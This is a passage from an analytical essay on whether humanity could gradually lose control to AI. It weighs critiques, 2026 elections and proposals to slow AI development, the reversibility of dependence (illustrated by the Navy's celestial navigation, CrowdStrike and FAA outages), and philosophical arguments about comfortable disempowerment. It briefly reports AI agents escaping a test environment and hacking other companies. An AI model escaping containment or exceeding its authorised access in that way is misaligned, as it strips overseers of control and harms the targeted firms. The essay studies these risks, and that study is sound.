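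People act on their interpretation of what is happening, which may differ from the facts. Depositors who believe a healthy bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The political effect of a round of layoffs may depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether the public blames AI. A warning can also turn out to be wrong because enough people believed it and prevented what it predicted. Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect extremely advanced AI, possibly before it exists.

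How people interpret these losses can lead them to organise resistance. Luddite textile workers in England smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects a rival camp of people who would defend AI because their jobs or businesses depend on it. Personal experience could add to both camps, because some people will love the AI that cares for them while others will rebel against being watched and directed.

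Countries are also likely to diverge. Kulveit and colleagues call the disempowerment they fear "global and permanent", but Jedlička expects the European Union's social protections to soften the effects of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to tightly control how companies use AI. These differences, together with disputes inside each country, could lead to serious conflict. He thinks a smooth decline with little opposition is very unlikely.

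The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that AI could help the police stop protests early. But this answer is weakest for the early years, when people still have most of their leverage, and Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about how people would use that leverage.

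But conflict would not necessarily help people keep control. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička himself says that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. A war would also give every government a reason to automate faster. Control of AI by a ruling party is also very different from control by citizens.

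Jedlička presents the historical cases as suggestions of what might happen and gives no probabilities. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The critique therefore gives good reasons to expect a fight over AI, but not to expect the public to win.

### The pushback of 2026

American politics in 2026 fits Jedlička's expectation of resistance. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that in November voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

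The elections also tested whether wealth from AI can buy political power. Most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, lost their races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One of them, Senator Darlene Graham, had received $4.5 million in AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that the super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. In the model's terms, the link between money and the state was weaker than the industry had hoped.

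This was a single election, in which Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then favoured faster AI adoption. But Republicans in Congress tend to support data centres anyway, so many of the 13 might have lost for other reasons. Money may also have more influence on issues that voters aren't watching. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own community, where they can see it and vote against it, but they can't vote on each office's decision to stop checking its software.

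In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Resistance has also come from inside the AI industry. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures within days, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI supported the letter's aim in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

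The signatories were trying to change the course of AI because of what they expected it to become, which is how Jedlička's social singularity would begin. But they were responding partly to sudden events. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A gradual loss of control might never produce such an alarming event.

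In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. It rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a version of the self-improvement limit internally, lasting 14 days.

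On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under its first guardrail, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.

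These proposals mainly address dangerous models and AI that improves itself too quickly. A slower pace would give workers, courts and voters more time to adapt, but an insurer would still have the same reasons to replace its staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if every AI system does what its user wants, so Burnham's first guardrail would not be enough. The principle of human control could do more if governments also applied it to how companies and public agencies use AI.

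### Resistance under competition

The employees who signed the July letter acknowledged that no company can realistically slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two firms deciding whether to keep people in charge. The United States faces a similar dilemma with China, because it could fall behind if it slowed down alone.

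A company's refusal to supply AI can fail if competitors take its place. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to replace it, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But nearly a thousand employees of those two companies urged them to hold to similar limits. A company that depends on scarce engineers can't simply ignore them, although it may be able to once AI does more of their work.

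Many people outside the industry would also lose money in a slowdown. Roughly 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and about a third of Americans' wealth is in those shares, according to Axios. Jedlička's camp of AI supporters could therefore include people who dislike the technology but depend on pensions invested in it.

Amodei argues that competition can also improve behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are cheap and attract staff or customers, but less so for those that cost a company a large contract. Amodei also has an interest in believing that a leading AI company makes the others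 safer. He accepts that commercial competition can also drive standards down, and wants legal requirements for the whole industry.

A law would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone by imposing the same rules on every company in the country. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and many members want stronger regulation. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Amodei's plan has also been poorly received outside his company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

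Rules in one country would not stop competition between countries. Davidson is fairly optimistic about this, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that even parties who would all gain from cooperation may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Some leaders might also knowingly accept an AI takeover after a century of wealth and power for themselves.

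The people who have resisted in 2026 still have leverage. Companies need the engineers who signed the letters, and politicians need the voters who opposed data centres. So these campaigns are better evidence that people can act early than that they could regain control once employers and governments no longer needed them.

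## When dependence can be undone and when it cannot

People already depend on many systems that they still direct. A long national blackout would kill many people in any rich country, and few people there could grow enough food to live on. But governments and voters still influence how power companies and farms operate. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024 without causing blackouts. Dependence becomes a permanent loss of control only if people can neither take a function back nor change how machines perform it.

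### What taking a function back requires

Suppose a city hires a company whose AI system runs the water supply. To take over later, the city would need several things, and it could lose any of them while the taps still work.

| What the city needs | How it could lose this |
|---|---|
| People who can run the pumps, or learn in time | The engineers retire and nobody trains successors |
| Spare equipment | The city scraps the manual valves to save on maintenance |
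| Legal authority | A new contract lets the company keep the software and operating data |
| Another supplier | Rival companies close, or start using the same AI model |
| An interruption it can bear | The AI matches supply to demand so well that the city sells a reservoir |

Each of these decisions saves money, and residents might notice only lower bills. The city may not discover what it has lost until it tries to end the arrangement.

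Some of these things can partly make up for others, so the city doesn't have to preserve all of them. A full reservoir gives it more time to train people, and with a good alternative supplier it needs fewer engineers of its own. But engineers can do little if there are no valves for them to use or if the contract keeps them out of the building.

### Skills and jobs that people took back

The US Navy has revived celestial navigation, the skill of finding a ship's position from the stars and other objects in the sky, after largely abandoning it. By 1995 GPS could locate a ship to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant might get within 1.5 miles. The Naval Academy dropped its full course in 1998, and the Navy ended all training in the fleet in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). Training for ships' navigators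 returned in 2011 and lessons at the Academy in 2015, after officers became worried about cyberattacks and the lack of a backup for GPS.

The gap lasted about five years for ships' navigators and 17 years at the Academy. (*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, says the Academy dropped the subject only in 2006.) The Academy still had its sextants, although people had asked to buy them for museums and yachts when the course ended. The head of the Navy had the authority to order the subject back into the curriculum. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared his materials. A private foundation that tried to keep the skill alive once had more than 500 navigators, but it disbanded in 2002 because, its founder said, the old navigators had died.

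The Navy recovered only a little of its lost skill in celestial navigation. The Academy added three hours of lessons to an existing course, and nearly 600 midshipmen got some practice at sea over the summer. Michigan Public (2016) reported that when an instructor asked a class of 20 whether they had ever found their position by the stars, one raised a hand halfheartedly and another wavered. The Coast Guard still had sextants, but an article from the U.S. Naval Institute complained that most of them got more attention from people doing the annual inventory than from officers on watch.

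This skill was also unusually easy to recover, because it fits in a textbook and the positions of the stars hardly change. Knowledge of how to run a bank or a power grid goes out of date much faster, and after a gap of 17 years the old manuals might describe a system that no longer exists.

Companies have sometimes reversed automation more quickly. In 2018 Tesla removed a network of conveyor belts that was holding up production of its Model 3 car, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A little over a year later, Klarna was recruiting people again because service quality had fallen, although the assistant still handled most enquiries.

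Both companies noticed the problem quickly. They could also hire people who already knew how to do the work, partly because other employers had kept training and employing such people. If every company had automated its customer service 20 years earlier, Klarna would have had far fewer people to choose from.

### What outages show

Sudden failures are a different kind of evidence, because nobody chooses when they happen. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. An error in CrowdStrike's tool for screening updates had let it through.

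CrowdStrike quickly issued a correction, but computers that couldn't start were unable to download it, according to IBM's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*. Technicians had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) and CRN report that about 97% of the company's Windows sensors, the programs it installs on customers' computers, were online after six days and about 99% after ten. These figures include computers that never crashed, so they probably make the recovery look somewhat faster than it was.

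The consequences of the CrowdStrike outage varied a lot. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the services whose recovery the researchers could time, 58% were back within six hours, but 8% were down for more than two days. Delta Air Lines took six days to return to normal and put its losses at $500 million, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*.

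Recovery from the faulty CrowdStrike update was fairly quick because the company knew what was wrong, the repair was simple, many technicians could reach the machines, and nobody was trying to stop them. Hospitals that switch to emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Recovering from an AI system that resisted correction would probably be more like recovering from an attack than from a faulty update.

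In November 2026 several large systems failed within a week. Microsoft's email went down on November 11, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States on November 13. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems on November 16 and 17. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" that the events were connected, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

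The FAA's failure is the most instructive because the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, later explained the cause to Congress. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians tried and failed to install a router in Arkansas in October. When they returned on November 13, one of them forced the installation through despite signs of trouble caused by a flaw in the fibre optic line. The router set off a flood of messages that spread over a backup copper line and overwhelmed the network. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and controllers had trouble with both their primary and backup lines.

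The FAA grounded flights for more than four hours while technicians dealt with the fault, and airlines cancelled over 18,000 flights in three days. The agency also paused router installations nationwide. People could take back control because they had the authority to stop flights and because passengers could wait. The backup helped less than it should have because the fault had spread through it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the number of safeguards matters less than whether they can all fail for the same reason. For example, if a city's two water companies run the same AI model, a single fault in the model could disrupt both supplies.

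AI seems to have had at most an indirect part in these outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on urgent repairs to security flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

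After each of these failures, people mainly tried to get the same systems running again. Hospitals turned their computers back on, and airlines returned to the same air traffic network. The outages are therefore good evidence that society can survive an interruption of hours or days, but much weaker evidence that it could do without these systems or use them for a different purpose.

### Would switching off the machines "amount to suicide"?

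Theodore Kaczynski predicted that switching the machines off would one day "amount to suicide". That may already be true of shutting off all electricity overnight. But people can usually regain control of a system without a sudden shutdown, either by changing its goals or by replacing it gradually while it continues to work.

Suppose AI systems manage all of a country's food deliveries. Shops hold enough food for ten days, and people would need 60 days to organise deliveries themselves after a complete stop. Switching off all the systems would leave the country without enough food for 50 days.

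Now suppose the country has 20 regions of equal size and replaces the AI in one region at a time. Stopping the AI in one region cuts national deliveries by 5%. The other 19 regions can make up the loss by each delivering about 5.3% more, so nobody has to go hungry. At 60 days per region, the full replacement takes 1,200 days, or a little over three years.

Gradual replacement, however, requires spare capacity in the other regions, which an efficient system may have eliminated. The old AI also has to keep working properly while people replace it. The government has to continue the replacement for more than three years, probably through an election, while companies that profit from the old system lobby against the change. If citizens have already lost their leverage over the state, they may be unable to make it begin the replacement at all.

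Redirection would take fewer resources, because the machines and the people who maintain them could stay. But somebody would have to know what to change and be able to check that the system had changed. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people could never fully control advanced AI. He deliberately concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and accepts that people can fully control a program as simple as one that plays noughts and crosses. A system that manages food deliveries would fall between these extremes, so his argument does not settle whether people could redirect it.

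Stopping a system may also fail to stop the wider process. If the delivery AI has already told thousands of automated farms to plant the wrong crop, turning it off won't bring back the lost harvest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes intervention as a sequence of detecting a danger, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. Automatic limits can save time by stopping a dangerous action before anyone understands it, but they work only for dangers that someone anticipated.

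Kaczynski was right that dependence makes an off switch less useful. A city that can't go a day without its water company can't credibly threaten to leave, so the company can raise its prices or ignore the city's requests. Having a workable alternative gives the city some bargaining power, even if it never switches.

Dependence also makes it tempting to wait. Suppose the water system causes $10 million of damage a year. Replacing it would cost $50 million, and that cost rises by $10 million a year as experienced staff leave. Replacement would pay for itself in five years, but a mayor with four years left in office would be spending $50 million to prevent $40 million of damage in that time, so the mayor keeps the system. The next mayor would have to spend $90 million to prevent the same $40 million of damage. The city can reach lock-in this way even though replacing the system remains physically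 possible throughout.

### What makes a loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires anyone who claims that a loss of human influence is permanent to explain why every realistic way of regaining it would stay closed. A failure to regain influence by a certain date does not by itself make the loss permanent.

The paper also distinguishes between how much influence people have now and how likely they are to keep or regain it. Two governments might each leave 90% of their decisions to AI. One still trains officials to make those decisions and can cancel its contracts at a month's notice. The other has closed its training college and no longer owns its records. Citizens of both countries have about the same influence today, but those in the second country are much closer to losing it for good.

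This definition of an existential catastrophe is sensible, but it is a poor guide to when to worry. By this standard the loss in *WALL-E* was temporary, although more than 20 generations had lived and died without any say in where the ship went. The word "realistic" is also vague. Some readers might count a revolt that would probably succeed but kill a million people as a realistic way to regain control, and others might not.

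People can observe whether the ways to undo dependence are disappearing, even though they cannot observe in advance that it will be permanent. To guard against gradual disempowerment, the paper recommends maintaining human expertise, the right to contest decisions, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives well before any crisis. The city needs much the same things to take back its water supply.

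### How a society might notice in time

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence for each of the three systems they discuss. Statisticians and researchers already collect at least partial data on some of them.

| Proposed indicator | What exists now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy:** labour's share of income | Official US figures every quarter | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
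| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | National accounts mostly include AI's earnings in company income | Hard to separate from the earnings of other capital |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending without supervision | Apparently no regular public count; Anthropic has studied how much people supervise its own agents | Companies may not know or want to say |
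| **Culture:** popular content made by AI | Figures from individual companies, such as Deezer | Uploads and actual listening can differ enormously |
| How common and deep relationships with AI are | Occasional surveys, such as the one on teenagers by Common Sense Media | Frequent use doesn't show whether AI has replaced friends |
| AI's ability to persuade people or move them emotionally | Experiments by researchers and AI companies | Ability doesn't show actual influence |
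| **State:** complexity of laws | Researchers' counts of words and cross-references | A long law can be clear and a short one obscure |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Scattered announcements, apparently no regular count | Governments keep much security work secret |
| Whether democratic procedures still affect results | Yearly ratings by projects such as V-Dem, based largely on experts' judgements | Ministers could follow AI advice while every procedure stays intact |

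The best-measured indicator, labour's share of income, predates modern AI by decades. The indicators most central to the argument, such as who makes a company's major decisions, have the least data.

None of these measures has a known danger threshold, and Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research question. No society has lost its influence in this way, so there is no earlier case to calibrate the thresholds against. The same figure can also accompany very different outcomes, since a low labour share reduces people's influence much less if they still direct the capital.

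Kulveit and colleagues also want to detect feedback between the systems early, for example by tracking how much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation. Nobody has measured how strongly a loss in one system spreads to the others, and such tracking could begin to show this.

Companies could also satisfy an indicator without giving people more influence. If regulators counted the decisions AI makes, a company could have an employee sign off on each one. The count would fall to zero even if the employee never read what they signed.

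The deadline for reversing dependence is easier to find for a single function than for a whole society. If training a water engineer takes six years, and the last people who can teach the job retire in ten, the city has to start training successors within four years. After that, it would have to bring in expertise from elsewhere, as the Naval Academy did, or relearn the job from manuals.

The city could also practise by running the water supply without the AI for one day each year and recording how much water it delivers. A fall from 80% of the normal supply to 60% over five years would be a warning, even though nobody knows exactly what level would be too low. The city could test redirection too, by ordering the system to change its priorities and having an independent engineer check whether the change happens and how long it takes.

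Such tests have limits. A planned exercise on a quiet Sunday is easier to handle than a surprise failure in a heatwave, and a one-day test won't reveal problems that would only appear in the third week. Residents may object to low water pressure when the test is for a danger they have never seen. But a government could run similar tests on hospitals, benefit payments and food distribution, and publish how many of these services could last a month without their current AI supplier. If that number fell every year while the services kept improving, people would know that their dependence was becoming harder to undo before they needed to undo it.

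## Whether a comfortable life without control would be a catastrophe

Suppose every country gradually loses the ability to run any of its services without AI. Everyone is healthy, safe and content. Machines grow the food, treat the sick, write the laws and settle disputes. If the people of a valley ask the machines not to flood it for a reservoir, the machines usually comply. But nobody can force them to comply, replace them or switch them off. People live much like the passengers in *WALL-E*, except that they have no manual override.

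Few people in this world would complain. Kulveit and colleagues' argument nevertheless places it among *existential catastrophes*, the category that includes human extinction.

### Lost potential

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early, or to drastically and permanently limit how good its future can be. A comfortable world without human control might be an example of what the paper calls *flawed realisation*, in which civilisation reaches the height of its technological powers but permanently falls far short of the value it could have achieved. Such a world could be a catastrophe even if everyone in it were content, because it is being compared with what the future could have been.

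Kulveit and colleagues apply this idea to the economy, arguing that even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, people would lose the ability to direct resources towards their chosen ends, which would be "an enormous loss of human potential". They are less sure about culture. They call a world where AI makes most of the entertainment and fills many people's need for company "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would find it harder to keep harmful ideas in check. They add in a footnote that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

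Other definitions are harder to meet. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". On most moral views, billions of pleasant lives have plenty of value. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explores definitions that cover any event at least roughly as bad as premature human extinction. Most people would much rather live in the comfortable world than have everyone die, which suggests that such a world isn't nearly as bad as extinction.

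A comfortable life without control would be almost as bad as extinction if one counts all the lives that could ever exist. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life. If the machines kept ten billion people on Earth for a billion years, the total would be 10¹⁹ years, or one part in a million billion of that estimate. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist would disagree.

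However, this calculation has little to do with control. The same machines could settle other galaxies and fill them with happy people, and then very little would be lost. People who kept control might decide to stay on Earth and lose just as much. The machines' own lives could count as well. Greaves points out that, from an impartial point of view, AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe if the AI is intelligent and sentient. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord would also count any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity".

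Anyone who calls a comfortable world a catastrophe because people have lost control has to show either that control is valuable in itself or that a future people can't control will probably turn out much worse.

### A kind master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later said he liked the idea of being looked after like the family pet. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people should refuse such an arrangement, even if the AI were kind.

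The argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as *non-domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without being forced to respect the other's interests as the other understands them. On this account, a slave whose owner never gives an order is still dominated. The people of the valley are in a similar position, even if the machines have never flooded a valley against anyone's wishes.

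Sparrow considers several replies. One is that a friendly AI might act only in people's interests, but Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator might do the same. Another is that the AI might ask people what they want and listen to the answer. Sparrow responds that citizens are free only if they can stop a government whose reasons fail to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. Sparrow admits that the hardest case, an AI certain never to want to harm anyone, pushes ideas about freedom to their limits, but maintains that people would still be unfree as long as the AI could harm them if it wanted to.

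Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who could interfere in anyone's choices and could not be overthrown. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, however good God would be. Many people would find that conclusion awkward, but it doesn't refute the argument, because some atheists do hope that God doesn't exist. The philosopher Thomas Nagel said in 1997 that he did.

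Luck also gives a more direct reason to accept some domination. Suppose humanity becomes decadent and decides to destroy alien civilisations to protect its life of luxury. An AI that could overrule people would prevent the slaughter, while one that could never act against their interests would not. Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while still allowing something to step in for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over their children and would find it harder to look after them without it.

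But good parents prepare their children to manage alone, and their power ends when the children grow up, whereas the AI's power in the comfortable world never ends. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children, and isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

If machines have morally important interests, the ideal of non-domination would also count against permanent human control over them. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not.

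### Being looked after

John Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019) raises a different worry, which would remain even if people could dismiss the machines. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and take responsibility, while a moral patient is someone others ought to treat well. Most adults are both. Danaher fears that people who rely on robots for work, decisions and company will become mainly recipients of care. If a machine in the comfortable world brings soup to a sick person before the neighbours hear about the illness, the sick person is well looked after, but the neighbours have no chance to help.

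Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, a thought experiment from 1974, is also meant to show that feeling content isn't enough. The machine can give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the feeling of it.

Food and friends are real in the comfortable world, so Nozick's argument against the experience machine applies only where people are deceived. It would apply, for example, if people believed they had chosen their government by voting in elections that changed nothing. The intuition against plugging in is also weaker than it appears. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine that they had been living in the machine all along, about half wanted to stay if he told them nothing about their real lives. Some of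 the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from attachment to a familiar life, and people born into the comfortable world would presumably be attached to theirs too.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, reinterprets the enfeeblement that Stuart Russell warned about. For Rousse, the main danger is that people will lose the capacity to care, which means more than affection. It takes four skills:

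- noticing that something matters before anyone has calculated its usefulness
- putting a vague concern into words that other people can share
- committing to a person or project without a guarantee that it will work out
- coordinating with others by making requests, keeping promises and repairing trust.

The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognise a common kind of mistreatment at work and organise against it. Someone who lets AI draft every complaint and arrange every meeting gets little practice at recognising mistreatment or organising against it. If Rousse is right, people could be content because they no longer care about much, and they would also have lost the skills to object together.

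Rousse makes a philosophical argument and does not measure whether people are losing these skills. Losing control would not necessarily cause people to lose them. Machines could run the economy and the government while people still organised festivals, raised children and looked after sick neighbours. Rousse wants designers to build AI that leaves room for such things. Conversely, people who could overrule every machine might never care enough to do it.

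### The case for handing over

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares whether the decisions are good for people, not who makes them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself each century it stays in charge, and that putting aligned AI in charge would reduce this to 1%. The chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 35% with people in charge and 90% with AI. Someone who refused to hand over control would have to value it enough to accept much worse odds of survival. Even Bostrom, who wants to prioritize preventing existential catastrophes, accepts that one such catastrophe could be beneficial if it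 prevented a worse one.

Davidson's argument assumes that the AI is aligned, and he wants strong evidence of this before people hand over control. The argument also works better for questions of fact than for questions of value. A doctor may know which treatment would give a patient the most years, but the patient is usually a better judge of whether those years are worth the pain. *Who's in Charge?* warns that an AI which replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it aims to help. If AI decides better, that is a reason to let it decide, but not in itself a reason to make the arrangement irreversible.

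Another defence of the comfortable world is that most people already have little control. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Nearly three quarters of the world's people live under autocratic governments, according to the V-Dem project. Many of them have good lives anyway, so an ordinary person might hardly notice if humanity lost control.

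This is a good reason not to exaggerate what each person would lose. But large groups can still achieve what a single voter can't, and even dictators die or lose power. In the comfortable world, no group could change the system, however large. People today also make many smaller decisions that matter to them, for instance at work or in a local club, and the machines might take over those too.

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks how people could live well if machines did everything better. People could still enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. Golfers, for example, try to get the ball into the hole with a club, even though carrying it there would be easier. This is a convincing reply to the fear that life without necessary work must be empty, and a partial reply to Danaher, since people can be active and considerate in a game. It doesn't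 answer Pettit, because the machines could still stop people from playing.

### Three ways to give up or lose control

How well these arguments work depends on whether people chose to give up control and whether they can take it back.

| Argument | Given up knowingly, can be taken back | Given up knowingly, for good | Lost without anyone choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Against:** AI dominates people | Fails, if people really can take control back | Survives | Survives |
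| People become passive or stop caring | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| People live in an illusion | Fails | Fails | Survives if they wrongly believe they are in charge |
| Humanity loses its potential | Fails, while people can still change course | Survives, unless the AI steers very well | Survives, unless people are lucky |
| **In favour:** aligned AI decides better | Strong | Strong only if people are right about the AI | Weak, because nobody had to establish that it was aligned |
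| Most people direct little today | Survives | Weak, because large groups lose their influence too | Weak, for the same reason |
| Life can be good without necessary work | Survives | Survives | Survives |

In the first case, people might vote to let AI govern and hold a referendum every ten years on whether to continue. This is not quite the world described at the start, because people can still change it. They are therefore not permanently disempowered by the standard of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Davidson's argument is strongest here, since a mistake about the AI would not have to be permanent.

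But the AI must be unable to ignore or manipulate the vote, and Sparrow doubts that people could limit a superintelligence in this way. The worries of Danaher and Rousse also remain. After 50 comfortable years, voters might no longer know how to seriously debate whether to continue, and the referendum could become a formality.

Suppose people hold a vote after a long and honest debate, and 90% choose to hand over control permanently. Nobody has deceived them, so Nozick's argument doesn't apply. But the other 10% didn't agree, and neither did anyone born later. By Pettit's definition, even those who voted in favour become unfree, because they can't contest what the AI does afterwards.

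They might also have chosen badly. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could pick a future that seemed ideal but turned out to be terribly flawed. If the British of 1750 had permanently handed power to a machine that followed their values, it might still be protecting the slave trade. Bostrom concludes that people who are unsure what is valuable should preserve and improve their ability to recognise and steer towards it.

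A defender of the final vote could reply that a well-aligned AI would keep learning about ethics, perhaps faster than people do. That may be true, but people would have only one chance to judge whether the AI would. A permanent handover therefore makes sense mainly if staying in charge is very dangerous and a reversible handover would reduce the danger much less.

In the gradual scenario, nobody makes the choice. Nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution either, so this alone doesn't make the result bad. But it removes much of the support for Davidson's argument. Competition rewards AI that is cheap and effective, and people can come to depend on it before anyone establishes that it is deeply aligned. If life turned out comfortable anyway, that would be luck, and people could do nothing if it got worse.

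People's contentment would also be weaker evidence that all was well. According to the EA Forum's article on dystopia, Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by whether nobody, only some people or most people want them. A gradual loss of control could begin as the kind nobody wants, with each person going along because everyone else does. If machines made most of the culture, later generations might grow up wanting exactly what the machines provided.

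People who had lost control to machines could still live good lives. A game of chess, for example, would be just as absorbing if machines ran the power stations. The strongest objection to such a world is that people could not correct a serious wrong in it, such as a cruelty they had not recognised at first, even after they came to understand it.

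## How likely it is that everyone loses control this way

Tom Davidson, who would welcome a handover to AI that people had good reason to trust, doubts that a gradual loss of control by everyone is one of the main dangers from AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the scenario all depend on either misaligned AI or a few people gaining the power that everyone else loses. He guesses that versions with neither problem are about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or extreme power concentration.

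His guess is a ratio, so the probability it implies depends on how likely the other two dangers are. If the combined chance of a coup or an AI takeover were 20%, the chance of everyone losing control without either would be about 2%. A co-author of the paper objected that this comparison sets too high a standard, because a danger can deserve attention even if it is less likely than a coup or an AI takeover. Davidson agreed and softened his wording.

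Davidson doubts that the owners of capital and the people in charge of AI would lose control. But he thinks that markets, competition and cultural change could well disempower nearly everyone else, even if nobody at the top planned it. He counts this as power concentration. The difference matters a great deal, because people who kept control might still be able to change course.

### What counts as aligned

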